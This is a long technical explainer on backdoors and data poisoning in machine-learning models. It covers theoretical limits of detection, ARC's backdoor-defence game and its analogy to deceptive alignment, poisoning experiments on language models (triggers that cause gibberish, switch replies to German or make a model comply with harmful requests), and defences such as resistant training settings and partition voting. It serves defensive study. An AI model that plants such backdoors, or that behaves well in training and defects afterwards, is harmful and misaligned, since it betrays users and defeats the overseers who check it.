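Another limit does not depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker unless the set of possible data values is very small. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attack, explicitly or implicitly. *Neural Cleanse* assumes a small patch, and BAIT assumes a fixed output. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed when the assumption is right.

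### Checking the input instead of the model

A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives and refuse to act on the model's output. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the task of recognising triggered inputs as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game are functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class F, such as networks of a certain size.

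1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to tell which.

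The defender can read the function's full description and run it on as many random inputs as time allows. The class is defendable if some method wins with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Otherwise the attacker could win by removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input. The two cases would look identical, so no method could distinguish them better than random guessing.

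### Relearning the function and taking a vote

With unlimited computing time, the defender's prospects depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two different numbers, they can never assign 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. A class with a higher VC dimension is more flexible, and learning a function from it takes more examples.

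Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d. When ε is larger, the attacker can take d inputs that the class can label in any way and flip the answer on just one of them. The result is as ordinary a member of the class as the original, so nothing about it looks suspicious.

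When ε is small, the defender can win by relearning the function. Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses applicants based on a score, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class contains every rule that approves scores in at most two intervals, so its VC dimension is 4. The original rule approves scores above 0.5. The randomly chosen trigger is 0.2137, and the attacker adds a second approved interval, 0.0001 wide, around it. The defender receives the altered rule and the score 0.2137, which the altered rule approves.

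The defender draws 2,000 random scores, labels them with the suspect rule and fits the simplest rule that matches the labels. At least 80% of the time, none of these scores falls in the added interval. All the approved scores in the sample are then above 0.5, so the new rule refuses 0.2137. The defender repeats this with fresh scores and takes a majority vote. Most of the new rules refuse 0.2137, but the suspect rule approves it, so the defender flags it as a trigger.

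With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.4% of the time against any attacker limited to this class and this ε. That requires 2,000 training runs and four million labelled scores, although a few dozen votes would be enough in such a simple case. The defender needs no correctly labelled data, because the suspect rule supplies all the labels.

The guarantee is much less useful for large neural networks. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay to the paper, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a sign classifier with ten million parameters, ε would have to be well below one in ten million. If one sign in 100,000 has a yellow square by accident, a sticker backdoor changes too many answers for the guarantee to apply. Such bounds are notoriously loose for neural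 networks, according to the essay, so relearning may work better in practice than the theorem suggests. However, the theorem covers only triggers drawn at random, and real attackers choose theirs.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the many training runs with one random draw. The defender draws a function near the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and flags the input if the two functions give different outputs for it. This weakens the guarantee only by a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, the researchers suggest approximating the draw by adding random noise to the weights.

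### Defence with limited computing time

The best learner known for the general proof takes exponential time, which makes it impractical, but some classes have a faster one. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. The defender can use this algorithm for the relearning step. In the proof, about 920 votes and a small enough ε keep the chance of losing below 1%, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

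An efficient defence may not exist for richer classes. Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that are the same size and always produce the same outputs.

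The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. They then remove the part of the key that determines the answer on x*, hard-code the opposite answer, and obfuscate the circuit so that the defender cannot see the exception. Relearning the function doesn't help, because the answers on all other inputs give no usable clue about the answer on x*. An efficient defender does barely better than chance, even though the backdoored function differs from the original on only one input. Obfuscators of this kind exist in theory, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider backdoors that depend on them far from practical.

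Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k, reached by testing k different bits, receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the original and backdoored trees disagree on x*. They must then also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*. These can be at most a fraction ε of all inputs, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep. The deep leaf is probably in the backdoored tree, since a random input rarely reaches a very deep leaf of a tree with few leaves.

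The defender therefore only has to check the leaf's depth. For trees with at most 100 leaves and a 1% tolerance for error, the defender flags any input whose leaf is 14 or more questions deep. This works if ε is below one in 100 million. The check takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas any learning algorithm needs many examples. Nobody has established whether decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples alone.

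Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They have few other examples. Searching a circuit for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs can fail, because they give a backdoored formula in which every gate's inputs look common. Their proven examples of classes that are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable are artificial, and they have not found a natural one. One is a class of random functions, which differ so much that the attacker has no near-copy of the original to substitute. Another lets each function make an exception for a single input. The attacker then always has a near-copy, but the defender can check whether the given input is the exception.

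The game grew out of a concern about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The Alignment Research Center, where the four researchers did this work, compares such a system to a backdoored model whose trigger is any sign that training is over. The organisation acknowledges that the analogy is flawed, because ordinary training produces the deceptive model without an attacker, and the trigger depends on the model's reasoning instead of chance. Relearning might reproduce the deception, since a similar training process caused it. The essay concludes that spotting a deceptive model, or the moment it defects, is computationally infeasible in the worst case. However, developers can watch the whole training process, and the organisation suggests that this extra information might make detection at run time feasible.

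### Poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

In the circuit construction, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on training to install the trigger rule, and Kaneko proved that this rules out cryptographic hiding. Let V be the secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, and an algorithm called Train turns S into a model. Nothing else in the training may depend on V. Now define

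h(x) = 1 if the backdoor fires in Train(S) on input x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor works, it fires on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else, so h is an accurate copy of V. Any procedure that installs V has therefore learned it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get their own copy. It also follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

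A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have entered through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to output a fixed hostile phrase on triggers. The defender trained the same base model, using the same number of examples, to say whether a list was a trigger. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new lists, where guessing scores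 0.50.

| Trigger examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender succeeded or failed together. With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but they had memorised many of the labels without learning a rule that worked on new lists. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training could not learn this rule.

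Another experiment used triggers closer to those in published attacks on text models. An input counted as a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, and recorded the smallest that gave 95% accuracy. For every k, the median number of examples the defender needed to reconstruct the trigger was either the same as the attacker's or one step larger.

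Three published attacks gave similar results. Their triggers were sentence structure, writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

### Where the defender's examples come from

In most of these experiments, the defender received correctly labelled triggers. A real defender has to find them, and access to the weights does not provide them. Kaneko suggests collecting them by trying to make the model misbehave, or from records after an incident. Someone checking a newly trained model before its first use may have no triggers.

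Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the labelled examples a defender lacks. In the experiment with secret strings, Kaneko also ran PICCOLO on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers and labelled them by whether the backdoor fired. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, they needed about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. A defender who starts with only the model can therefore reconstruct simple triggers of this kind, but needs more examples as the trigger becomes more complex.

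The theorem also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It therefore does not cover attackers who design special training inputs around a secret key, tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights or write the function directly. Kaneko found that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these methods, and that no known poisoning attack uses them to obtain cryptographic hardness.

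### Data or the whole training

The value of a search depends on what the attacker controlled. Someone who trains their own model on scraped data, with trusted code and hardware, faces an attacker who controls only the data. If the attack works through labels, no cryptographic barrier protects the trigger rule. A search can still fail for lack of examples, but each triggered input found while the model is in use makes the rule easier to reconstruct. After an incident, the defender could collect such inputs and train a filter to recognise new ones.

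If the supplier controlled the whole training, a buyer's scan can still catch an attacker who was careless or used a standard method, and Reese and colleagues' results suggest that this has some value. But the scan cannot rule out an attacker who used one of the undetectable constructions, at least for the types of model those constructions cover. More computing time wouldn't change that, because the proofs apply to every efficient test, including tests not yet invented.

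The buyer can instead take some control away from the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attack in their paper changes only these. The buyer could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more computation than training does.

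This works only if the buyer is renting computing power and already knows which algorithm to run. The tax agency that bought a fraud-screening model has no such algorithm to check the vendor against. The agency can refuse the model, or use it in a way that stays safe even if the model contains a backdoor.

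## Choosing training settings that resist poisoned data

The tax agency has to work with a model its vendor trained. An engineer who trains a classifier on scraped data has more options, because the attacker controls only some of the examples. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends heavily on training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the number of passes through the data.

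Engineers already try many combinations of training settings to find the one that produces the most accurate model. *Mithridates* extends this search to find settings that also make the model hard to poison, without changing the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov named the method after a king of Pontus who, according to legend, took small doses of poison to build up immunity.

### Measuring resistance with a test trigger

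The engineer doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so they plant their own, a random pattern that covers 5% of the input and always comes with the same label. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, each picture has 3,072 colour values, and the pattern replaces about 154 of them. A pattern this large is easy to learn, so the model should pick it up from fewer poisoned examples than any realistic trigger would need.

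The engineer trains the model repeatedly at increasing poisoning rates and records the backdoor accuracy, the attack success rate of the test trigger, each time. Backdoor accuracy stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the climb begins to slow. For simplicity, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the rate at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values. If these are 10% and 100%, the resistance point is the rate that produces 55%.

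The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Find settings that give high accuracy on ordinary data. Settings from an earlier project will do.
2. Plant the test trigger at a range of poisoning rates and measure the resistance point of these settings.
3. Fix the poisoning rate at twice the resistance point and search again, this time for settings that keep the model accurate but stop it from learning the trigger.
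4. Measure the resistance point and the accuracy of the new settings.
5. Train the final model with the new settings on the original data, without the test trigger.

If the second search uses a poisoning rate below the resistance point, the model doesn't learn the trigger anyway, so the search has nothing to improve. If the rate is far above that point, only settings that ruin ordinary accuracy would keep the model from learning the trigger.

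The engineer also has to check that an unpoisoned model doesn't already associate the random pattern with the chosen label, and pick another pattern if it does. The measurement still works when the data contains real poison, because a model can learn several backdoors at once, and the researchers saw no interference between different triggers.

### Trading accuracy for resistance

Some search tools can pursue two goals at once. They return a set of configurations in which neither accuracy nor resistance can improve without the other getting worse, and the engineer picks one. Other tools need a single score to maximise:

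α·A − (1 − α)·B

Here A is accuracy on ordinary validation data and B is backdoor accuracy on validation data with the test trigger. Both come from the same model, trained on the poisoned data. The weight α depends on what the engineer will give up:

α = Δ_B / (Δ_A + Δ_B)

Δ_A is the loss of ordinary accuracy the engineer would accept, and Δ_B is the drop in backdoor accuracy they want in return. Suppose they would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut backdoor accuracy by 100 points. Then α is 100/103, or about 0.97. The accuracy loss lowers the score by about 2.9 points, and the drop in backdoor accuracy raises it by the same amount. This trade leaves the score unchanged, so the search will accept any trade with a better ratio.

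Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on four image datasets and one text dataset. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of examples.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Resistance point (% of data) | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7 → 90.5 | 0.035 → 0.120 | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8 → 91.4 | 0.031 → 0.121 | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 89.3 → 86.5 | 0.006 → 0.032 | 3 → 16 |
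| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.9 → 54.6 | 0.004 → 0.010 | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 70.2 → 68.9 | 0.402 → 1.566 | 10 → 39 |

The resistance point rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The CIFAR-10 factor is the largest but also the least precise. If the original settings had needed two or four images instead of three, the factor would have been 8 or 4. On FashionMNIST, the researchers also let the search change the network's design, and the resistance point rose by a factor of 6.9 while accuracy fell by less than one point.

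The gain also held for more realistic backdoors. The researchers strengthened four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 so that each needed less poisoned data than usual, then compared the original settings with the resistant ones.

| Backdoor | Resistance point (% of data) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Test trigger | 0.006 → 0.032 | 5.3 |
| Faint pattern on correctly labelled images | 0.018 → 0.066 | 3.7 |
| Trigger whose label depends on the image's true class | 0.053 → 0.143 | 2.7 |
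| Single pixel | 0.194 → 0.588 | 3.0 |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 0.256 → 0.776 | 3.0 |

Larger gains in resistance reduce accuracy much more. Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about tenfold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points and left a classifier that was right less than half the time. Even then, 312 poisoned images were enough to plant the test trigger, which may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who can already place 16. The single-pixel trigger needed about 4,700 images under the same settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that certified defences such as RAB reduce accuracy by a comparable amount and cover only triggers of one to four pixels.

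Sacrificing the first few points of accuracy therefore provides most of the worthwhile gain in resistance to poisoned data. A hundredfold improvement would require another method.

### The computing bill

The first search on CIFAR-10 trained 99 models and the second trained 360. Measuring the resistance points took another 27 or 54 models, depending on whether the reported 27 cover both measurements or only one. The total is 486 to 513 training runs of 8 to 10 minutes each, which would take 65 to 86 hours on one GPU, or 7 to 10 hours on the researchers' nine GPUs.

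Most engineers would run the first search anyway as part of ordinary tuning, and it takes 13 to 17 of those hours. Searching for resistant settings adds about four times that. Someone who only wants to know how exposed their current settings are only needs to train 27 models, which takes about four hours.

Total computing time grows with the length of each run. An ImageNet model took 170 minutes to train, so the same number of full runs would occupy one GPU for about two months. The researchers reduced this time by stopping unpromising runs early. Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is infeasible, but fine-tuning one on a small dataset may be practical.

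### Why settings make a difference

A poisoned example contradicts the rest of the data. To fit a few stop signs labelled "speed limit", the model has to learn an exception to a rule that works well everywhere else. Training settings that discourage such exceptions make the model learn the backdoor more slowly.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, made this idea measurable by giving the poisoned examples a variable weight β. For each β, they found the classifier weights w that minimise

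L(D, w) + β·L(P, w) + λ·Ω(w)

L is the classifier's error, D the clean data and P the poisoned data. Ω penalises complicated rules, usually by summing the squares of the weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Adding such a penalty is the classic form of regularisation, a term for techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

The backdoor learning curve plots a classifier's error on triggered test inputs against β, which sets how much influence the poisoned examples have on training. As β rises from 0 to 1, the error falls because the classifier learns to give the attacker's label. In a two-dimensional example, a weakly regularised classifier learned the backdoor at a low β, while a strongly regularised one learned it only when the poisoned examples counted as much as the clean ones.

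The steepness of the curve at β = 0 gives a single score for vulnerability:

θ = −(2/π)·arctan(∂L/∂β)

In this formula, L is the error on triggered test inputs. The score θ lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the classifier barely responds to the poison, and a value near 1 means that it learns the backdoor very quickly. The engineer can estimate θ from the clean classifier alone, without retraining at each poisoning rate. The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, so it suits simple classifiers better than deep networks.

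Cinà and colleagues found that how fast classifiers learned the backdoor depended on the strength of regularisation, the amount of poisoned data, and the size and visibility of the trigger. They also found a range of settings in which classifiers were accurate on clean data and still resisted the attack. *Mithridates* depends on such a range existing.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's search can adjust several kinds of regularisation. Label noise gives some training examples a random label, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, and gradient noise adds random values to it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, explained 36% of the variation in ordinary accuracy between configurations but 5% of the variation in backdoor accuracy. Label noise explained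 10% and 6%, respectively.

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, had the largest influence on backdoor accuracy, at 7%. No setting had much influence alone, so an engineer probably can't get the same benefit by adjusting just one. The differences between the two lists help explain why resistance can improve without much loss of accuracy.

### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

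Language models fine-tuned on poisoned text tend to learn the main task before the trigger. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues tried to use this delay as a defence by ending training after the model had learned the task but before it had learned the backdoor. They worked with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and three text-classification datasets.

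One way was to restrict capacity by freezing the original model and training only a small add-on module, whose adjustments all passed through a bottleneck of a few numbers. In one test, where the attacker had inserted meaningless words into film reviews, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. Common add-on modules without this extra bottleneck did not defend well.

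Fewer passes through the data or a lower learning rate also reduced the ASR in most cases, with little loss of accuracy. The exception was an attack that used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger in news articles. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting the articles changed them so much that the model learned the trigger early, which left no good point to stop training.

An engineer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell when the model starts to learn it. Planting a test trigger, as in *Mithridates*, could provide an early warning, since the test trigger is easier to learn than most.

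### What happens to rare classes

Training settings that make a model ignore three poisoned images can also make it learn less from a small group of genuine ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and searched for settings that resist poisoning. These settings lowered the classifier's accuracy on cats.

Overall accuracy can hide such damage. Suppose 1% of road signs warn of level crossings, and resistant settings cut accuracy on those signs by 30 points. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, which an engineer might accept. Engineers should therefore compare the accuracy of every class before and after the search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more examples of rare classes or adding fairness as a third goal of the search.

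### Is the test trigger really the easiest?

The method protects against unknown attacks only if every realistic backdoor is harder to learn than the test trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who wants anything beyond a strong backdoor needs more poisoned examples. A small trigger gives the model less to learn from, and correctly labeled poisoned examples make the link between trigger and target harder to learn. Published attacks used poisoning rates from 0.05% to 50%, though some might have worked at lower rates.

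The researchers confirmed by measurement that a trigger covering more than 5% of the input would be easier still. They call such attacks pointless because an adversarial patch covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool a model without any tampering with its training data.

This argument is only partly convincing. An attacker has to compute an adversarial patch from the target model or a similar one, and the computation largely determines what the patch looks like. But the designer of a backdoor can choose almost any pattern, such as the print on an ordinary T-shirt. An engineer worried about large triggers should repeat the measurement with a larger pattern.

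The experiments support the claim for the attacks they covered. All four realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 needed more poisoned images than the test trigger, both before and after the search, but the margin shrank. The attack with correctly labelled images needed three times as many as the test trigger under the original settings (9 against 3) and about twice as many under the resistant ones (33 against 16). The search had targeted the test trigger specifically, so resistance to other backdoors improved less. An attacker who knew the final settings might narrow the gap further, but the researchers did not try to build such an attack.

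The claim also excludes attacks on one particular input, which may need only a single poisoned example because the model just has to memorise that input. It does not cover natural trojans or triggers computed from knowledge of the model either. The resistance point is therefore a useful measurement, but it does not certify that a model is robust.

### Count the examples, not the percentage

An attacker targeting a language model does not need ten times as many poisoned examples when the dataset is ten times larger, although a resistance point of 0.032% seems to imply this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text, as is usual. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the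 start of an ordinary document, a trigger and then gibberish.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents was therefore enough for the largest model, even though they made up a share of its training text more than 20 times smaller.

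Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

A resistance point measured on a small dataset may not hold for a larger one. Suppose an engineer saves money by measuring it on a pilot set of 1,000 examples and gets 5%. If that percentage held for a training set of 100,000 examples, the model would withstand almost 5,000 poisoned ones, but 90 could be enough to implant a backdoor. Engineers should therefore report the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset along with the resistance point, and measure it again when the dataset grows.

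The *Mithridates* results loosely fit this advice. Across the five datasets, the original resistance points differ by a factor of 100 when measured as percentages, but only 17 when measured as counts. The models and tasks also differ, so this comparison doesn't test the rule.

Limits on contributors also work better as a fixed number of examples than as a percentage of the dataset. If each contributor may supply up to 0.01% of a dataset with 100,000 examples, an attacker needs five to nine accounts to place 50 to 90 poisoned examples. With a million examples, one account would be enough, if the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same. A fixed cap of ten examples per contributor would keep the number of accounts needed from falling as the dataset grows.

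The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. Searching for resistant settings is therefore still worthwhile, as long as the engineer judges them by how many poisoned examples the attack needs.

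The order of the data also matters. In tests on Llama 3.1, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the fine-tuning data. Poison at the beginning lost its effect as training continued on clean data, and poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. These results suggest using the least trusted sources first and the most trusted last, though the researchers did not test this as a defence.

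Their experiments used simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The results do not settle whether more complex backdoor behaviour needs more poisoned data as models grow, or whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Extra clean data made little difference in those experiments, but in others it made the attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labelled 7. The training set also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

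The researchers then tested the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set, this rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect of the extra data depended on which digits it contained.

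Without clean pictures of 0 to 4, the network could link the label 7 to either those digits or the patch. Adding those pictures rules out the digits, so the network relies on the patch, and the backdoor also works on digits that the attacker never altered.

An experiment with a language model gave an even clearer result. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

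Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation discourages the model from linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76.

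The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It can't explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. The experiments also used small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves.

An engineer who tests a suspicious data source by training on it alone may find nothing, then create a working backdoor by mixing it with good data. *Mithridates* avoids this mistake because it plants the test trigger in the full training set. Its midpoint rule can fail, however, because it treats the backdoor accuracy from a fully poisoned dataset as the maximum. With 30,000 lists in total, the share of German answers was 0% without poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of them were. The midpoint between the two ends is zero, which doesn't measure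 resistance. Using the peak as the maximum would solve this problem.

These findings may be consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. When they trained models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, they always included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger for the model to refuse. Their training data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues consider essential, so adding more clean data may have had little further effect.

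### Attackers who choose their own settings

*Mithridates* assumes that poisoned and clean examples go through the same training, which isn't true in federated learning. There, many participants, such as phones, train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server averages their updates. A malicious participant can poison its data and also train with any settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov extended their method to this case and raised the share of participants an attacker must compromise on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 9%. But their attackers used the server's training settings.

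Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, dropped this restriction. The server announces one set of settings for honest participants, which the attackers see and adapt to. A "greedy" attacker picks the best response to each setting separately. A "stochastic" attacker searches for the best combination of its settings, which takes more computation. In most tests, 10% of 100 participants were malicious.

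Higher learning rates helped the defender here. When honest participants raised their learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest ASR the attackers could reach fell by 4 to 52 points across four attacks. Making 20 passes through the local data in each round instead of 2 lowered it by 13 to 62 points. Both changes give honest updates more influence on the shared model, and Lachnit and Karame add that a high learning rate acts as regularisation.

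In the fine-tuning experiments, lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data made poisoning harder. Advice about a setting for one kind of training therefore doesn't apply to another, and engineers have to measure the setting's effect in their own system.

The researchers recommend one combination of settings against all four attacks. The table shows two results against the stochastic attacker. The FoolsGold defence gives less weight to participants whose updates look suspiciously alike.

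| Measure | A3FL attack, with FoolsGold | Chameleon attack, no other defence |
|---|---|---|
| ASR during the attack | 95.0% → 72.8% | 72.3% → 12.3% |
| Average ASR afterwards | 65.0% → 19.9% | 40.1% → 10.3% |
| Rounds until ASR stays below 50% | 994 → 8 | 312 → 0 |
| Clean accuracy during the attack | 85.4% → 85.5% | 88.9% → 84.7% |

The "before" figures use the settings from the original attack papers, which often favoured the attacker. In the A3FL paper, for instance, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Part of the improvement therefore comes from correcting a weak baseline.

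Good settings almost eliminated the Chameleon backdoor. Against A3FL, they mainly made the backdoor fade after the attackers left. While the attackers were participating, nearly three-quarters of triggered inputs got the attackers' intended label, so a system that malicious participants can keep rejoining would remain exposed.

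## Training many models and taking a vote

Good training settings raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, but without a proof, an untested attack might need fewer. An engineer who controls the training can get a proof by training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote of their predictions. Each example reaches only one model, so a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few votes. But each model learns from little data, so the vote is usually less accurate than a single model trained on all of it.

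### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of models, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number.
2. Divide each example's number by k. The remainder decides which of the k parts the example joins.
3. Train one model on each part.
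4. Show a new input to all k models and output the label with the most votes.

The hash must depend on the example alone. If the engineer assigned examples to parts in rotation, one extra example near the start would move every later example into a different part and change nearly every model. With the hash, inserting or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

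Suppose label c wins with n_c votes and a rival label c′ has n_c′. A changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore survives any combination of up to ρ insertions and removals, where

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

The maximum runs over all rival labels, and the brackets mean rounding down. Ties go to the label with the lower number, so t is 1 if the rival has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

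For example, 250 sign classifiers vote on a picture: 150 for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for "warning". The gap between the top two is 90, so the certificate is 45 examples, or 44 if "speed limit" would win a tie. Replacing an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The certificate therefore covers 45 added pictures but only 22 replaced ones, whatever their content or labels.

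The engineer can compute this without a clean copy of the data. If the attacker added at most 45 pictures, the clean dataset is within 45 changes of the one the engineer has, so training on it would have produced the same answer.

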